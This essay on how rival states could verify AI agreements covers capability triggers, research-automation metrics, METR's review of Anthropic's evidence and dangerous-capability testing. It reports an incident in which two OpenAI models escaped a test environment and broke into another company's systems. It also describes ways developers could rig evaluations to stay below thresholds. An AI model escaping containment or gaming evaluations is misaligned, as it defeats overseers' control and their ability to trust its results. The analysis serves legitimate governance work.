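# Who would measure AI capabilities, and how rival states could trust the results, when evidence triggers stricter verification

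## Why stricter checks would depend on evidence both sides accept

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is complying. Arms control treaties depend on it because few states will give up a weapon unless they expect to notice when a rival keeps one. Researchers have begun to ask how verification would work for artificial intelligence (AI), where an agreement might limit how developers train powerful models or require them to run safety tests before using one.

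Harack, Trager and colleagues surveyed ways to verify an AI agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state can observe a rival without its consent, through satellites and intelligence work, which diplomats call national technical means. Or the two states can cooperate, with the inspected state trying to show that it is keeping the agreement while the inspecting state examines whatever evidence it can get. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have both roles.

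Verification of AI has to rely mostly on cooperation, because most of what an inspecting state would want to know is inside buildings that the inspected state controls. A satellite can identify a data center, the warehouse of specialized computers on which developers train and run models, but it cannot show what the computers are calculating. Harack and colleagues therefore concluded that observation without consent is of limited use for checking rules about computation.

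### How strict the checks should be

A verification standard sets how reliably and how quickly checks must detect violations, and how intrusive the checks will be. A loose standard for AI might require yearly declarations about large data centers, which the other side compares with satellite images. These checks would miss some violations and find others late. A strict standard might require monitoring devices inside the data centers and access for foreign inspectors at a few days' notice.

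Strict checks are expensive, and they also raise security concerns. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff": states believe that the openness they need to prove compliance also makes them less secure. Strict checks also take time to prepare. According to the same survey, rules about what data centers compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides have verified and that can run computations without revealing private data. The survey uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can split training among many small sites and that treaties cover AI held by armies and intelligence agencies. Checks that work under those conditions intrude deeply into a state's affairs.

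Whether stricter checks are worth their drawbacks depends on how much a state could gain by cheating, which states do not know. A secret lead in AI might grow if the leading state uses its best systems to build better ones. It might also fade as rivals copy the methods, or because armies and factories take years to put new software to use. Missing a single violation could be catastrophic if the lead would be decisive, but only a minor problem if it would fade.

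Suppose, using invented numbers, that a violation takes place and the inspecting state can tolerate an expected harm of 1 unit from failing to notice it. If an unnoticed violation would do 5 units of harm, the checks can miss one violation in five, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. If it would do 100 units of harm, they can miss only one in a hundred. The same two states, under the same treaty text, would therefore need much stricter inspections if the technology became more powerful.

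The proposal is therefore an adaptive standard for verification, which would become stricter or looser as evidence about AI capabilities changes. The parties would begin with lighter checks that they can tolerate now and commit to stricter ones if AI reaches certain capabilities. The appeal is mostly political, because a government that doubts the danger and would refuse foreign monitors in its data centers today might still promise to admit them if the danger turns out to be real.

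If the monitoring equipment takes five years to build and the evidence arrives only two years before the dangerous capability does, the parties spend three years with the wrong checks after it appears. They could build the equipment in advance or agree to act on much earlier and weaker evidence. Either choice loses some of the savings that made the adaptive standard appealing, so its advantage over a fixed standard is smaller than it first appears. It still looks better, if only because a strict fixed standard may attract no signatories and a loose one may fail when it matters.

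### From a measurement to an inspection

An adaptive standard depends on four steps in sequence. First, someone measures a capability signal, which is a quantity or test result that the parties take as evidence of what AI systems can do. Second, the parties accept the measurement. Third, the signal crosses a trigger, the agreed value at which stricter verification begins. Fourth, the stricter checks start. The main candidates for the signal are the share of AI research that AI performs, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the computing power used in training.

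A treaty that uses evidence of AI capabilities to trigger stricter checks can fail before the trigger, if one party doesn't believe a measurement the other produced. Drafters would probably spend most of their effort on the later steps, the trigger and the checks that follow it.

Suppose states A and B agree to light checks until one of them has a model that can complete 50 of 100 agreed AI research tasks. A's own developers run the tasks, A reports the score, and B has no other view of the model. Suppose also that the true score is 62, that A would lose 10 units from strict checks through lost secrets and delay, and that it would lose 40 units if B caught it in a false report. If A falsely reports 41, its expected loss is 40 multiplied by the chance of being caught, so A does better by lying whenever that chance is below 25%. The chance may well be that low under light checks, because the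 strict checks that would raise it begin only after A admits to reaching 50.

Say B begins with a 30% belief that A's model has passed 50. A report of 41 would lower that belief if B could trust it, but B knows that A would send such a report whether or not the model had passed, so B's belief stays at 30%. Even if A is honest and its model really did score 41, B has no more reason to believe the report. B must then choose between demanding strict checks that the treaty does not yet allow and living with a risk it can't measure.

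If B ran the test instead, it would have a reason to report a high score, because the strict checks that followed would open A's laboratories to a rival and slow A down. A would therefore have as much reason to dismiss a score of 62 from B as B had to dismiss a 41 from A.

The example is harsher than real life in some ways. Employees leak, spies sometimes succeed, and a government may prefer to boast about its AI rather than hide it. These factors make exposure more likely or lying less tempting, and in some cases they might be enough. But they are a poor basis for a treaty, because neither side can tell in advance how well they will work.

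What follows, I think inescapably, is that an adaptive standard cannot be light all the way through.

Checks on compliance can start out loose, but the measurements that trigger stricter checks have to be hard to fake from the first day, when the parties have agreed to very little else.

### Four tests of joint trust

Jointly trusted evidence is evidence that rival parties both accept as genuine, relevant and not manipulated, even if they dislike what follows from it. A measurement earns that status if it passes four tests:

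1. The measurement tracks the capability that matters.
2. The testers measured the real system.
3. Neither side could have biased the result.
4. The measurement exposes no secrets beyond the result.

A measurement can do well on most of these and still be useless. A fair, public exam that anyone can give to a company's released model exposes no secrets, and neither government can easily rig it, but the company may have a stronger model that it has not released. The Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An inspector who tested only the company's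 products would not have come across the prototype.

B's spies might also steal a copy of A's best model for B to test. B may be quite sure it has measured the real system. But A can reply that B altered the copy or invented the score, and B cannot easily answer without revealing how it got the model. The evidence might justify B's own decisions, but B can't use it to persuade A to accept inspectors.

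The two requirements that are hardest to meet together are measuring the real system and protecting its secrets. The surest way to confirm that a model is the real one is to closely examine it and the computers it runs on, which is what its owner wants to prevent. The tradeoff between transparency and security therefore arises before any strict inspection begins.

### Where the diplomacy stands

Some of the demand for tools of this kind comes from inside the AI companies. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE, in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They fear that AI research automation,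 the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, since less cautious rivals would gain ground, and that the companies want neutral guidance that can verify a slowdown. This is good evidence that people close to the technology think such tools are missing, but weaker evidence of international agreement. The companies named in the two news reports are American or British, and the request sets no trigger.

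The United States and China agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials thought the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing might hold back for the same reason.

In September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments established a regular AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, said that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".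 In announcing the dialogue, the White House called its subject "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence".

Both governments planned another round of talks for November. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list such an exchange. A week before the November leaders' summit ended, the clearest public hint of cooperation on measurement had therefore come only from the US.

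Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Neither report mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. It is unclear from these accounts whether officials held that round or what it produced.

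The two governments have not announced any shared measurement of AI capability. Exchanging testing methods would help them agree on which tests track the capabilities that matter. But each government could adopt the other's methods and still test its own models in private, which would leave B in the same position as in the example. The incident channel has a similar weakness, because the first account of an incident would normally come from the state whose model caused it. The channel also deals with incidents after they happen. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri made that point and proposed that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

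The closest thing to a trigger in the public discussion is a Chinese suggestion for a common scale for grading AI risks. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-linked account on what the November round should discuss, puts this scale at the top of the list. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control. A future trigger could refer to those definitions, but someone would still have to measure a real system in a way that both governments believed.

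## Measuring how far AI has automated AI research

The automation of AI research matters most to people who fear a sudden lead, because a developer whose AI speeds up its research could turn a small lead into a large one.

A larger speedup gives the leading developer a larger lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and that each will work ten times as fast once its models reach a certain level. In the three months between A reaching that level and B reaching it, A makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. If the speedup were only 1.3×, A would make about four months' worth of progress in that time, and its lead would hardly change.

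Nobody knows how much automating AI research would speed up progress. Some economic models imply that it could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect at least some acceleration but think that a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could limit it.

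### What inspectors could count

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and human oversight. The seven below are the most relevant to triggering stricter verification. The last column lists ways to cheat, most of them inferred from weaknesses that Chan and colleagues describe.

| Metric | What it captures | Who holds the data | How a developer could hide automation |
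|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | How well AI does set research tasks, such as replicating a paper | Anyone with access to the model | Test with poor tools, or leave out high scores |
| Human-AI comparison trials | Whether people still add anything to what AI does alone | Whoever runs the trial | Choose tasks that suit people |
| Staff surveys | How much help researchers think they get | The developer | Word the questions to draw low answers |
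| Researcher time | Whether researchers have moved from doing the work to directing AI | The developer | Relabel activities |
| Headcount | Whether fewer people do the research | The developer, with rough outside estimates from sites such as LinkedIn | Keep surplus staff, or retitle them |
| Distribution of compute | How much computing power goes to AI working inside the company | The developer, with rough outside estimates | Record internal use as customer use |
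| Capital share | How much research spending goes on computing and how much on people | The developer | Move costs between budgets |

Research evaluations are the easiest to repeat, and an outsider can run them without the developer's records. But benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, and models soon reach the maximum score, after which the test can't measure further gains. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort and tools that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, so a developer that wants a low score can put less effort into it.

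Trials that compare software developers working with and without AI come closer to real work. METR has run such trials, but in February METR (2026) reported that the design was becoming unreliable. The trial was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the heaviest AI users. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the benefit was too low. It mainly blames developers' rising expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. This is a problem for a treaty because the method gets worse as AI gets more useful.

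Surveys are cheap to run, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median reported increase was 3× for speed of work and between 1.4× and 2× for value of work. A trigger of "a doubling, as reported by staff" would have been met on the speed question but perhaps not on the value question.

The remaining metrics come from company records. The simplest is capital share, the fraction of research spending that goes to computing. A developer that spends $5 billion on research computing and $1 billion on all other research expenses has a capital share of 83%. If the trigger were 80%, the developer could reclassify $1.5 billion of its research computing as the cost of serving customers and report 78%. Capital share can also be misleading when the records are accurate, because one huge training run raises it whether or not AI did any of the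 research.

Headcount is even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable just before full automation because each can direct more AI work, so a company could be hiring while automation accelerates.

Of the records, the distribution of compute looks the most promising to me as a check between rivals.

AI agents that do research have to run on chips, which are easier to count than hours or opinions. If a developer devoted a growing share of its computing to internal agents, that would be hard to explain away. This share is also among the most sensitive figures on the list, because competitors could learn from it how much computing a developer has and how the developer uses it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect such data confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies, but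 they could hide a large speedup at one developer, which is what a rival state most wants to see. If one of five developers became ten times as fast and the other four stayed the same, the average speedup would be only 2.8×.

Even if every developer reported honestly, the share of research work that is automated could be a poor guide to how fast research can go. AI could take over nearly all of the work while one human step, such as choosing what to study, still limited the pace. If the automated steps take almost no time and people still do 5% of the original work, research runs at most 20 times as fast as before. If people do 1%, the limit is 100 times. An increase in the automated share from 95% to 99% would therefore raise the possible speed fivefold. Chan and colleagues warn about this effect, and also that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened. Both problems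 would leave states less time to prepare stricter checks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, the company's own model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

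Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) calculated what the figure might imply for researchers' overall output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8×. Variants of the calculation gave 2.3× to 2.9×. All of these assume that a new line of code is worth about as much as an old one, but AI may simply write longer code. If half of the new lines were padding, the same formula would give 2×.

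Employees' own estimates were higher. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The essay also describes a test of research judgment, the part of the job that people still mostly do. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The trend is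 informative, but a rival government would notice that Anthropic chose the moments and used its own model as the judge.

By August, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", with a person supervising, correcting and approving. These categories describe automation more directly than lines of code do, but someone has to decide what counts as a task and how much of it is "most".

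Anthropic's risk report of August 14 rated the danger from automated research as low. The company was less sure of that rating than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). The company also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that it does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

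OpenAI has published similar kinds of figures. Bodkin and colleagues list staff productivity, experiment speed, how much researchers use coding agents for different tasks, how often the agents succeed and how often people have to step in. Fortune (2026) called the picture in a September OpenAI blog post unusually granular. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

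Outsiders can check very little about how far AI has automated AI research. Bodkin and colleagues searched public code from AI projects for the labels that coding tools leave behind. They found none in early 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 labels appeared on about 17% of proposed changes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These figures cover different projects, so they needn't match. Developers can also remove the labels, so the search may miss some AI-written code.

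Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of these metrics would lead it to limit its work. Both companies have thresholds in their safety policies, but describe them in words. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI's "High" threshold as an effect equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold covers AI that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling it (hugobowne, in *Autonomy Threat Models*).

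Two governments could agree to use a doubling of overall progress as the trigger, accept the same measurement of productivity, and still disagree about whether the trigger had been met. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. If the observed gain is 4×, researchers would need to become about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that AI making researchers' labor about five times as fast would be enough. A measured gain of 4× would be a tenth of the way to the threshold by the first estimate and most of the way by the second.

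### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

METR's review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February is the best public example of an outsider checking a developer's claims about research automation. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.

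METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how the company got that result. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Both an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have chosen it.

Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR objected, and assumes in its updated review that Anthropic will correct the claim.

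A treaty could require stricter checks once a quarter of a developer's researchers no longer call replacement unlikely. The share was 5 in 16 (31%) before the follow-up, which would have triggered the checks, but at most 1 in 16 (6%) afterwards, which would not.

The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR treated the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

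METR was more worried about the coarse answer options, and about asking staff to judge AI's effects at all, since its own trials had made it doubt that people judge them well. It also thought Anthropic had chosen the wrong threshold by considering only full automation. Research could still accelerate enormously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed mainly because of evidence outside the report: its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use with no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That reasoning is sensible, but it depends on the model being public, and nobody outside Anthropic has months of experience with Model 2.

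The review was also slow compared with the technology. METR began it on March 6 and published its findings on May 8 (METR 2026). The review did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using in March.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive passages from METR's review, and because the process was still a pilot, it could also veto the whole review. It did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants the company to be able to redact passages but not veto reviews in future. According to Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not.

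A rival state would start from a much worse position than METR, which received unpublished documents, talked to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. When METR had only a summary, it was willing to assume good faith. An inspecting state could not safely do the same, because the inspected state would gain from a low result. METR's review also shows that a survey can lean towards a low result without anyone lying, since a coarse scale, a leading heading and a few friendly conversations would be enough to bias it.

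The veto would be a bigger problem between rivals. If the inspected state could block any review it disliked, the inspecting state would see only favorable ones and learn nothing from them. Announcing each review in advance, with a fixed publication date, would help because a missing review would then be a warning. But the more useful lesson is probably that a treaty should start with evidence the inspected state does not control, and use staff surveys as background. Even METR, with its access and goodwill, could not rely on the survey and instead used evidence that Anthropic did not control.

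### Independent evidence that points both ways

From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and its test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

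METR also found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that the models could not yet make major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training. AI that can't invent a training method may still speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who can.

An experiment in Anthropic's June essay makes the models look more independent. Agents built on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

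However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Whether AI can do research alone depends partly on how much of the research one counts as task setup.

A treaty would therefore have to say whether its trigger is AI's autonomy or the pace of progress. On this evidence, a trigger requiring AI to make important discoveries unaided would probably not have been met by October 2026, but one requiring a marked acceleration in progress might have been. A state whose developers were ahead would have reason to prefer the autonomy trigger, because it would probably be met later. The pace trigger seems better for a state worried about a rival suddenly taking the lead, since the rival could do so without its AI ever working alone.

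The pace of AI progress is also an imperfect measure of automation, because progress can speed up for other reasons. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos Preview's apparent jump ahead of the trend in the spring. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speedup, but it had the company's internal data.

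METR's estimate was still very uncertain, and it would not have been surprised if the true pace had been 1.3× or 3×. The threshold in Anthropic's own policy, a doubling, falls near the middle of that range. If AI accounts for 80% of a 2× speedup, its contribution is about 1.7× or 1.8×, depending on how the credit is divided, which is just below that threshold. Governments could therefore argue for or against stricter checks by citing opposite ends of METR's range, without misrepresenting the evidence.

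A rival would also have trouble repeating METR's inquiry, which depended on Anthropic's records and staff. Tracking trends in the test scores of released models requires no such access, so it is much better suited to a suspicious observer. But these trends leave out internal models such as Model 2, and they can't show whether automated research caused an acceleration.

### Whether any red line would track the danger

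Some researchers doubt that a precise trigger for research automation can work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but some doubted that effective red lines could be drawn for it. Bodkin and colleagues quote one participant: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress that people fear.

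The metrics above support this. "AI writes 80% of the code" is a concrete threshold, but Anthropic passed it when, by its own account, AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. "AI has doubled the pace of progress" is much closer to the danger, but nobody can measure that speedup to within a factor of two.

Bodkin and colleagues would instead test whether people understand the research they are responsible for. In their proposed comprehension audits, independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. The audits give a clear result and address the fear that people will lose control of the research process. They are less useful for measuring speed, because a team could understand its work perfectly and still be progressing very quickly. The auditors would also need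 to see the code and experiments in detail, so a government seems unlikely to admit a rival's auditors under a light verification regime. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading developer.

Treaty drafters could instead combine several rough signals, as Chan and colleagues recommend for tracking automation in general, and let any one of them trigger the stricter checks. Suppose there are four signals, and a cheating developer has an independent 50% chance of hiding each. It would hide all four about 6% of the time. But using more signals produces more false alarms. If each signal has an independent 5% chance of going off wrongly in a given year, at least one will do so in about 19% of years. That might be tolerable if an alarm first led to a closer look at the evidence, and foreign inspectors came only if that review supported the alarm.

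The 6% is too optimistic if all four signals come from the same company's records, because a developer that can falsify its time sheets can probably falsify its accounts too. Combining signals helps much more if at least one comes from a source the developer doesn't control.

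## What dangerous-capability tests can show

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. They could provide a signal that doesn't come from the developer's own records, and they relate more closely to what governments fear than a share of research spending does.

Linking a test score to real harm requires several judgments. Testers choose the tasks and the people to compare the model with. They try to bring out the model's best performance, score it, and then infer from the score what would happen outside the test. Two honest teams could disagree at any of these steps.

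### From a task to a claim about danger

Cyber tests are the easier kind to build, because a computer can simulate a network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two types in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a whole simulated network. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

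Testers cannot ask people to make a biological weapon, so biology tests use substitutes. The cheapest is a written exam. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in specialized laboratories, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Trials with people are closer to the real task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. About half could use AI in addition to the internet.

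The choice of task can greatly change a test's result. In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that on problems that could be solved at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both trials used models from around the middle of 2025. The need for hands-on skill probably explains much of the gap, and a treaty would have to specify which kind of task counts.

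Test results also depend on what a model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, without laboratory work or a statistically significant result, in which the developer compared its new model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese one. This is a sensible way to estimate how much danger releasing the new model would add. But if each model only has to be about as safe as the last, many small increases in danger could add up to a large one without ever triggering stricter checks. A treaty would need a fixed baseline, such as novices who have only the internet. Baselines for cyber tests are also rough. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on just over a third of its narrower tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

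The testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can. They can give it software tools, improve the prompts, train it further on the task or have several copies work together. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), matches this effort to the resources of likely attackers. A company worried about lone criminals could therefore stop much earlier than a government worried about a rival's intelligence service. A treaty between rivals would need testers to match the effort an intelligence service could make.

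Elicitation is harder when the test includes people. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who used them. METR (2026) reports that 40% of participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image to the AI, although images might have helped it spot mistakes. Both trials therefore partly measured how well beginners use AI.

A computer can check whether a model captured the flag, but partial success needs interpretation. In the laboratory, the AI group was no better than the internet-only group at finishing the whole sequence, though a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The same data could therefore set off a trigger based on steps but not one based on finished sequences.

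Finally, evaluators must decide what the score means outside the test. AISI's test ranges have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The inference is even weaker in biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and biology experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the actual figure. Of the 65 who later learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

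If a treaty tied the trigger for stricter verification to the score itself, the two governments would have that argument during negotiations rather than later.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that the model is incapable, because the testers may have stopped too early. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could finish a test called The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have truthfully reported that every model failed.

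The same model can therefore score above or below a trigger threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A treaty might require stricter checks once a model has at least a 50% chance of completing a certain hacking task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

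| Budget per attempt | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | 51% | 97% |

With the larger budget, two attempts are enough to cross the trigger. Better tools could have the same effect by raising p. The table probably overstates the value of repetition, because a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason, and real defenders may notice the first attempt. Cost would not stop a government, though, since AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

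A state that wanted to avoid stricter checks could simply run the agreed test with a small budget.

An inspecting state could also make a test too easy. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports some tests in which models were told whether each answer was correct and allowed to keep trying. That seems fair for hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked, but less so for laboratory work, where a mistake may not show for weeks. The inspected state could object that the test was easier than the real task. Even so, a success under generous conditions shows that the model has the ability, which makes it much more informative than a failure under poor conditions.

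Failure to draw out dangerous behavior is stronger evidence of safety when testers have tried hard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much stronger. In one example, a model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and both rates are equally likely at first. If testers try 520 prompts and get no harmful answer, the chance that the model has the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. In another example, a skilled attempt to draw out dangerous behavior would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to 10%. These rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that a treaty would gain more from a few skilled attempts than from thousands of routine prompts.

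### Two readings of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described "a leap" in the model's cyber skills. The company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

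AISI's tests supported the claim. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, however, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that third-party testing had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to be on par with Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) helps explain the disagreement. It separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and developing an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of a known weakness.

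The evidence on exploit development was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

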